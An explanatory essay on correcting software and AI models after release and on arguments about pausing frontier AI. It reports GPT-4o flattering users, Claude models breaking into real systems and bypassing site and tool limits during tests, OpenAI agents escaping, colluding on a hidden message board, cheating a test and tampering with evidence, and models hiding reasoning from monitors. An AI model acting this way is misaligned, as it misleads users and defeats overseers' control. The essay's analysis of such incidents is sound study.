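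Small firms seldom have anyone to install patches, so they depend on products that update themselves and on cloud companies that patch their systems for every customer at once. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require manufacturers to supply security updates for as long as people can expect to use a product, normally at least five years. This requirement resembles the 1974 American rule that made carmakers repair defects free of charge, but software can be repaired without the owner doing anything.

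Automatic updates can also spread one mistake to every computer that installs them. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Companies can reduce this risk by sending an update to a few machines first and checking whether they fail. Until the update reaches the other machines, they remain exposed to the flaw it fixes, and an attacker who needs only a few hours may get to them first.

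## Releasing AI models and correcting them in use

AI companies also release products with faults and correct them later, but they can't patch a model quite the way they patch a program. The behaviour of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, depends on billions of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of text. A programmer can usually find the line of code that causes a bug, but nobody can point to the weights that make a model flatter people. The developer instead has to train the model further, change its standing instructions or return to an older version, and any of these can also change other behaviour.

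### From GPT-2 to current practice

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others, so at first it published only a version less than a tenth its size. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model, and OpenAI built a program that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

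It is hard to tell whether the staged release prevented misuse or GPT-2 was never dangerous, as many researchers said at the time. OpenAI also didn't fully control the delay. In August 2019 two recent master's graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, which had taken about $50,000 of computing to train.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet. This let it watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or replace the model for everyone at once. Most leading developers now release their best models this way. They repeat a cycle of testing a model, releasing it to a few people, monitoring it, correcting it and releasing it more widely.

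OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checks a new version of the model in ChatGPT. Automated tests measure skills such as mathematics and coding, experienced staff talk to the model, and safety tests mainly cover ways a malicious user could do harm with it. The company then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. For riskier models, limited release can last much longer. Only certain customers had access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found thousands of software flaws, while Anthropic used it heavily for its own work.

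Releasing a model in stages helps most with rare faults. Suppose a fault harms one user in 100,000. A thousand testers would have only about a 1% chance of encountering it. A trial with a million users would produce about ten cases, and a release to 500 million would produce about 5,000. Stopping after the trial would spare nearly all of those people, but only if somebody recognises that the fault caused the ten cases.

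### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who had mental health problems or had come to depend emotionally on the chatbot.

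The fault came from a late stage of training called reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, such as those for accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI later concluded that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, had together weakened the main score that limited flattery.

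Giving user feedback more weight can reverse which answer scores higher, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the main score gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user feedback gives the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If feedback counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 5.4. If it counts for half, the flattering answer does, by 7 to 6.5.

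The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were already studying related problems. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable test results instead.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same evidence as the training. OpenAI had trained the model to earn more thumbs-up, then counted a high rate of thumbs-up as a sign that the model was good. If people enjoy flattery in the short term, a more flattering model will do well in both the training and the test. The expert testers were valuable because they judged the model by a different standard.

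By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's monitoring of the new version over the weekend had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The exposure, as the term is used for software flaws, therefore lasted about five days.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them exactly. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even small updates. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, had found OpenAI's first explanation short on detail but compared the longer one to a good report on a system outage.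 Both explanations came from OpenAI itself, and there was no outside investigation like those that follow aviation accidents.

The rollback was easy partly because few people had grown attached to a version that lasted only days. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. So many users protested at losing the old model's personality that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Collingridge expected a product to become harder to correct as other technologies came to depend on it, but people's attachment to a product can also make it harder to correct.

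### Preparing society as well as the model

A company can correct only its own models, so several writers have proposed widening the approach to have the rest of society prepare for AI's harms as well.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, gives the most general version in The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*. He rejects both the complacent optimism of dismissing risks and the defeatist pessimism of seeing no answer except stopping. A "solutionist" eagerly looks for risks in order to solve them, and counts greater safety as part of progress. Crawford admits that people used to learn about safety from disasters. X-ray technicians, for example, worked without shielding, and many lost their hands. He approves of the move towards testing products before release, though he thinks excessive caution has stunted nuclear power and delayed medical treatments.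 His essay explains well why people who favour technology should care about safety, but it offers little help if a risk turns out to have no solution.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more specific in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, partly because test results can be misleading. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is little use for warning doctors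 early.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience and reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread, that falling costs will make the limits harder to enforce, and that a society relying on a few companies' models is vulnerable if one of those models fails or leaks. Their alternatives include early-warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI. They admit that one of their proposals, making powerful models widely available, could backfire if somebody builds a superintelligence.

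In September 2025 they clarified that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable. Later that year they published a list of shared views with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", broadly a system that matches people at almost everything, and that such a system would not be normal if companies deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon such systems could be built.

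Jamie Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort possible defences by when they interrupt a harm. Some avoid the harmful use, some defend against it so that it does no damage, and some remedy the damage afterwards. These categories resemble Haddon's before, during and after, and likewise help people remember defences they might otherwise forget. Bernardi and colleagues thought that controlling which models exist would become less practical as more developers became able to build them.

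In 2025 Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, used the name "adaptation buffer" for the period between a dangerous ability's first appearance in the most expensive models and its arrival in models that nearly anyone can get. If a model with some ability costs $100 million to train, and that cost falls to a third of its previous level each year, a group with $1 million could train one after ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.2 years. If the cost falls to a tenth each year, the buffer is two years. It ends much sooner if somebody publishes the weights of a capable model. The British cyber agency forecasts that openly available models will match the best current hacking abilities during 2027, which implies a buffer of about a year at most.

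Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from 2026, proposes both laws and public defences. The laws would require companies to test their most powerful models and pay for independent reviews, and would let a government block the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The defences would protect against biological attacks and hacking. Anthropic admits that its plans for AI systems that escape their developers' control are less developed. It suggests learning to detect such systems and building ways to contain them or shut them down.

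To make the proposals easier to compare, the table applies each one to the same threat of someone using AI to help make a dangerous virus.

| Proposal | What people would do |
|---|---|
| Solutionism | Test models for this ability before release, and develop safeguards along with the models |
| Resilience | Restrict dangerous materials and equipment, whether or not the buyer used AI, and invest more in preventing pandemics |
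| Avoid, defend, remedy | Check orders for made-to-order DNA (avoid), clean the air in buildings (defend), treat patients and produce vaccines (remedy) |
| Adaptation buffer | Have those measures working before cheap models gain the ability |
| Anthropic's proposals | Check DNA orders, watch for new outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment and allow governments to block a dangerous model |

Nearly all of these measures would also help against natural epidemics or terrorists without AI, so governments have reason to fund them even if AI matters less than expected. Some are more robust than others. A buyer can get around DNA order checks by finding one supplier who doesn't check, while clean air protects the people in a building whatever happens elsewhere.

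The main disagreement is over restricting the models themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since dangerous information is already online. But a lack of tacit knowledge has also held back would-be weapon makers, and a model that can explain why an experiment failed may supply some of it. In 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues published a test of practical virology questions. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. This result weakens the comparison with a web search, although answering questions about viruses is different from growing one.

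### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update because the weights were on its own computers. Once a developer publishes weights, anybody can copy them, and the developer can't force later corrections on users who don't want them. A staged release can also end before the developer intends. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

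Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had undone the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. A developer who tests only the original model before publishing it therefore hasn't tested the modified versions that some people will use.

Before publishing a model's weights, developers can keep it on their own computers for a year and release it only if the year goes well. They can also test how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. In the same month, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported that models trained on text without dangerous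 biology resisted much longer attempts to teach them that material afterwards. The protection was incomplete because the models could still use such information when somebody supplied it in a prompt.

People who favour open weights also point out that outside researchers can examine an open model in far more depth, that defenders can adapt it to their needs, and that fewer organisations depend on the same few companies. These are real benefits, and GPT-2 shows that an irreversible release can turn out to be harmless. But the benefits make only some releases worth the risk. Publishing a model that could help someone cause an epidemic is a decision nobody can correct, which is the kind Collingridge advised against.

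### Models that stay inside the company

A company can avoid an irreversible release by keeping its strongest models to itself, but then the public cannot find their faults. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Some employees want future models to stay inside the companies, and others want training to stop.

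Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't check how common these fears are. But neither company denied the problem to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Staff still learn from the models they use, and internal use is extensive. Anthropic has searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work for signs of trouble. But internal use lacks variety. Engineers who ask a model for code all day are unlikely to find out that it encourages a lonely person's delusions. Internal use also lacks outsiders who notice problems and complain, so someone has to search for those problems deliberately.

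Events in 2026 suggest that harmful behaviour by AI models is difficult to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records and disclosed them in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, the company came across the records its search had missed and found the fourth case, which dated from January.

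It then searched 481 million records. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, though a reviewer from the same family of models might miss the same things as the model under review.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world effects.

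The company could report only the cases it had found, and finding them can take months. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. OpenAI noticed in about three days that an update had made its model flatter users, but by then hundreds of millions of people were using it.

Anthropic corrected the problems faster once it knew of them. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This reduces the delay in detection from months to almost nothing for behaviour the program recognises, but the company still depends on searching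 the records afterwards for anything else.

### Whether the failures will be small enough to learn from

Everyone survived the failures described so far, but *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) argues that people may not survive later ones. Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution. He previously held the same role at the UK's AI Security Institute and has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, and that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide whether it does. This rough estimate reflects the fact that some of the most basic disputes about AI are unresolved. He wants a pause now because he expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course.

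Wildavsky had also excluded dangers of this kind from trial and error. The dispute is over whether AI poses such a danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think people would notice a dangerous system early, because organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has done well on less important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as fast as possible ignored the traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before letting it run a factory. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it.

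This works if a system behaves the same way when the stakes are low as when they are high. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because the company's engineers had programmed them to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. The cars passed for years until researchers measured their exhaust on the road. An AI model could learn to behave this way without anyone programming it to, if training rewards it for passing tests. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher told her that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

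The break-ins and the unintended actions on websites are some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because models misbehaved in small ways before anyone trusted them with anything larger, and their developer changed its procedures. But this evidence covers only models that people could still catch. Volkswagen's fraud was discovered because the researchers could test the cars in a way the software had not been built to recognise. Developers need similar checks that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, and these get harder to make as models improve. If a capable model could recognise the checks, a year without detected misbehaviour would not show that no model was misbehaving.

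### Whether safety work only postpones a worse failure

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt the approach for a different reason. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from eventually falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. The philosophers argue from four premises that AI safety work may be like the chalk.

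1. AI will certainly fail at some point. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will probably be.
3. Safety work makes AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not do safety work of this kind. The philosophers call this conclusion highly implausible. They present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

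The hazard rate helps test them. Suppose that without safety work the chance of a first failure is 10% a year, and the damage from a failure grows by 3% for each year the failure is delayed. In the table, a failure in the first year does 1 unit of damage.

| Safety work | Chance of ever failing | Expected damage from the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (10% every year) | Certain | 1.4 |
| Halves the yearly chance (5% every year) | Certain | 2.3 |
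| Halves it, then reduces it by a fifth each year | 22% | 0.25 |

In the second row, safety work only buys time. The failure comes after twenty years on average instead of ten, and by then it does more damage, so the argument is right about this kind of work. In the third row, safety work keeps getting better fast enough that the yearly chances of failure add up to a finite sum. This makes the argument's first premise false, and the expected damage falls by more than 80%.

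Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that fast, because it depends on fallible people and institutions, and because near-perfect safety requires precision that destruction does not. Even if AI improves defences and dangers equally, they expect the balance to fluctuate, and a period when dangers are ahead would do the most damage if it came late in the process. They are right that a great deal depends on how fast safety improves compared with how fast the potential damage grows. If damage grew by 30% a year in the third row, it would grow faster than the risk fell, and the expected damage would have no limit.

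However, there may be a limit to how bad the damage can get. If the worst outcome is the death of everyone, delaying a failure that would already kill everyone can't make it worse, and anything that lowers its chance is worth doing. The philosophers accept that their argument doesn't apply once damage reaches such a limit, but reply that an AI might do worse than kill everyone, for example by torturing people indefinitely.

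The third premise is true of some safety work. Researchers interested in safety helped develop the technique of training models on people's judgments of their answers. This technique is very much like chalk, because it made models better behaved but also made chatbots useful enough to attract hundreds of millions of users and a great deal of investment. Unlike that technique, a stockpile of masks or a system for spotting outbreaks does not make AI more powerful. The philosophers exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, and they accept that a measure that both prevents a fall and softens it, such as handles fixed to the rock, might be a good idea.

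Their argument also counts only the first failure. They discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but saving it is obviously right. They reply that with AI, an early disaster might lead people to prevent the later ones. That is possible, but elsewhere they argue that people learn from failure too slowly to keep up with AI. If people do learn well from a disaster, they can presumably also learn something from smaller failures, such as a flattering chatbot or a break-in during a test, which are far below the threshold of 10,000 deaths.

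Staged release can reduce or increase the risk of catastrophe. It exposes weaknesses while models are less powerful, but each successful correction may also persuade investors and customers that the next, more powerful model will be safe enough. The philosophers give this as one way safety work could bring a catastrophe closer.

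## Whether to stop, slow or continue frontier AI

Correcting AI models after release works only if the early failures are small enough to survive. People who doubt the failures will be that small disagree about whether companies should stop building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), slow down or continue. Their answers depend on whether they think anyone can stop the technology and whether anyone can make it safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, changed part of his answer during 2026.

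### Amodei's three essays

*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January, calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe was so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He expected authoritarian countries to carry on even if companies in every democracy stopped, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop or to enforce an agreement. But he thought people could overcome the risks if they acted decisively and carefully, and he called the odds good.

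He held the prediction that AI will inevitably destroy humanity to a stricter standard than his own prediction that rival governments would never agree to slow down. He rejected the first because it relied on a vague conceptual argument, and he pointed out that AI systems keep surprising people who reason from first principles. But his own prediction was about negotiations that had barely been tried.

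By June Amodei wanted the US government to make safety tests mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 12 September he went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Under what he calls *pacing*, companies would go on training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

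He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared this process could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second reason was an incident at OpenAI in July.

He still thought that the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter had made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so using them to study these dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer to the objection that a delay only postpones the harm.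 But it also means that a pause becomes useful just when it becomes difficult, as Collingridge described, because by then companies have customers, investors and rivals close behind.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI was still "both infeasible and undesirable", but that slowing down had become necessary. In January he had thought a slowdown impossible, and his reasons for thinking so remained. Greater danger makes a slowdown more valuable without making it easier. A slowdown did become easier when his competitors began to agree. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he too wanted to pace the frontier and would let in outside evaluators. The technology analyst Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the heads of several other companies agreed within hours, although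 Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not, and Washington soon called the idea a hoax.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

Between 8 and 20 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on its own computers escaped those computers and broke into other organisations' systems. Their main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board.

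*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) summarises the investigation and OpenAI's own report. Of the tens of thousands of agents running in July, 1,196 found a message board, and more than 700 of them used it to discuss cheating. They were taking a test of hacking skill that included tasks that could not be solved honestly, and within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They also tampered with the evidence. Agents had been using the board since May, writing in something close to English, and OpenAI repeatedly failed to notice.

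Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with the same motives and greater abilities could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is his own judgment, and OpenAI is his main competitor, but he also said that similar, milder incidents had happened at Anthropic.

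The incident supports both sides of the argument over learning from small failures. People survived it, outsiders investigated it, and other companies could learn from it. But those who expect to catch dangerous behaviour early have to explain why a company with full access to its own systems missed this for two months. It is hard to judge how often agents would behave this way in ordinary work, because a test that nobody can pass honestly pushes them unusually hard towards cheating.

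### How much a speed limit would slow AI

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks of each new model when they start training it or using it internally, submit it to government or licensed testers, and give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The government could block a model's release or training if the risk was unacceptable.

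The other two principles concern speed. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could also stop companies from training or using models above certain levels of ability until their safety measures had caught up. Parekh compares this to a licence to train.

Anthropic has begun some of this voluntarily. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, though it can use the model for safety work immediately. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and begun moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

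Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses the group's forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to estimate how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
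| 14 days' wait for every improved model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. All the figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

The delays are small because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model lets them work 20% faster than the last. During a 14-day wait, they do work that would have taken 11.7 days (14 ÷ 1.2) with the new model, so they lose only 2.3 days. Over six generations, they lose 14 days. If the wait for each model were 75 days, they would lose 75 days over the same six generations, which is close to Lifland's estimate.

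Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that even if no progress happened during each 14-day wait, six generations would gain only 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that they can hardly see their own hands. He argues that slowing down is not enough and that they have to stop the car.

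Whether he is right depends on how thick the fog is. A car needs about three times the distance to brake at 90 km/h as at 50, so slowing down can save a driver who sees the edge from forty metres away, but not one who sees nothing until the car goes over. Amodei thinks researchers can recognise the danger in time if they go more slowly, and the July incident is evidence that OpenAI, at least, could not do so at its usual speed.

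Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He disagrees with Amodei about thresholds because he thinks the science of assessing risk is so weak that officials would have to rely on contested judgments to decide when safety has caught up. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could measure more easily. But under such a limit, a company would gain nothing by making its models safer, and Amodei prefers thresholds partly for that reason.

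Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, raises a more basic objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei writes that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". Mowshowitz agrees that careful work solves most of the problems of today's models, but thinks Amodei assumes without argument that the same will be true of much more powerful ones.

### If one company stopped

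Amodei added in November that he believed safe AI was possible, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic could keep that promise on its own, but doing so would not stop AI. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic explained its founding on the grounds that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have companies focused on safety at the frontier.

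An example with invented numbers shows how these two statements fit together. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think there is a 30% chance of catastrophe if the company keeps going, 40% if it leaves the field to less careful companies, and 5% if everyone stops until researchers know more. Let *p* be the chance that the others follow Anthropic's example. If Anthropic stops for good, the chance of catastrophe is

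40% × (1 − *p*) + 5% × *p*.

This is below 30% only if *p* is more than about 29%. But if nobody can build AI safely, Anthropic's care makes no difference. The first two figures are then equal, and stopping is better if there is any chance that others will follow. Amodei's promise is therefore consistent with his reasons for continuing. But it sets a very demanding condition, since the leaders in this example would continue despite expecting a nearly one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

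In the autumn of 2026 the writer Scott Alexander started an argument over whether safety-minded companies should stop regardless of what others do. He called this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and opposed it. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his case in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks one probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he wants the most careful companies to have the lead, so that they can use it to make their models safer before careless rivals catch up, which a company that has stopped can't do. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by Mechanize, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) similarly argues that precautions take time and money that only a company with a lead can spare.

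Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that anyone could use this reasoning. He argues that a plan to race ahead because "we are the good guys" amounts to the same thing whether cautious researchers or nationalists adopt it. If each company and country believes it is the careful one, all of them race. According to *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander replied that his first choice is still a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the more careful companies. Buterin's criticism is strongest where outsiders can't check who is careful. Independent evaluators would help with that, but they can't make a competitor slow down.

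In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because they "can't stop the train" has a duty to do everything possible to change those circumstances. He doesn't claim to know whether it is ever right to build such a technology on the grounds that others would build it less safely.

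In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving proposes a less drastic course, in which one company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes if nobody follows. Suppose that in the earlier example such a pause shrinks Anthropic's lead and raises the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 32% if the others carry on. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of the others following is more than about 7%, far below the 29% needed to justify stopping for good. Irving admits that companies find it hard to act on ambiguous evidence, such as a partial slowdown by a rival that may or may not count as following.

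### People who think control is out of reach

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want everyone to stop developing frontier AI. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI models more than they design them. Training rewards what a model does, and many different inner goals can produce the same behaviour. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply none. A superintelligence might likewise pursue something that matched its developers' wishes only during training. Engineers would have to get its goals right the first time, because a system powerful enough to defeat humanity would not let them try again. Yudkowsky and Soares think this problem can be solved in principle, but not soon.

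Amodei answered this kind of argument in January. He said it assumes that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, while his researchers have found real models to be much more complicated. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from models that are not yet powerful enough to test the theory. And if single-minded systems turn out to be more effective, competition will favour them even if today's models are different.

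Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter. He thinks people could not control a superintelligence even if it tried to obey them. He compares the person in charge to a chief executive whose staff think and work many times faster than he does. They would have to make most decisions without him, and he could not follow their explanations of the decisions they did bring to him. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues against building systems that combine high intelligence, broad ability and independence, but supports building powerful tools that lack at least one of these.

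Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the strongest claim, that nobody will ever fully control a superintelligence. He illustrates several kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. One that interprets the order sensibly pulls over at the first safe place, and one that understands the passenger's wishes may drive on to a service station with a toilet. Each car is safer or more helpful than the last, but makes more of the decisions itself. Yampolskiy concludes that people have to give up either safety or control.

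He also relies on results from mathematics. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every possible computer program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So nobody can write a perfect safety checker for every program. But engineers can prove things about particular programs designed to be easy to check, as they already do for some aircraft and railway software. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't show that every superintelligence must be uncontrollable, though it does mean we can't build one in any way we like and rely on a perfect test afterwards. No one yet knows how to prove much about the behaviour of today's large models.

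Yampolskiy also asks more of AI than people ask of other technologies, since nobody controls cars or aircraft perfectly. He replies that a superintelligence would make an enormous number of decisions, so even a tiny chance of disaster in each would add up. This is the hazard-rate argument again, and it fails if the chance of disaster per decision falls quickly enough.

The table compares these answers.

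| | Can people stop frontier AI? | Can people make it safe? | What they propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | No, nor slow it substantially | Yes, with good odds | Build it carefully |
| Amodei, November 2026 | No, but they can slow it | Yes, given enough time | Speed limits and outside checks |
| Lifland | Perhaps, if China agrees | Yes, but only after many years | Pause now and negotiate |
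| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes, by treaty | Not with present knowledge | A worldwide ban |
| Aguirre | Yes, by limiting computing power | Yes for tools, no for superintelligence | Build only tools |
| Yampolskiy | Yes, if developers choose to | Never completely | Don't build superintelligence |

### Whether governments could agree on a halt and check it

Others reject a halt because they think countries could neither agree on one nor verify it, a view taken in an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. There are good reasons for this view. AI has enormous military and commercial value, a model is a file that anyone can copy, and a data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

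A halt is easier to imagine for AI than for most software, though, because frontier models need so many specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, as Borretti also emphasised. A single country would therefore find it harder to defeat a ban, because if a few suppliers refused to sell, it would first have to build its own chip industry, which China has spent years trying to do.

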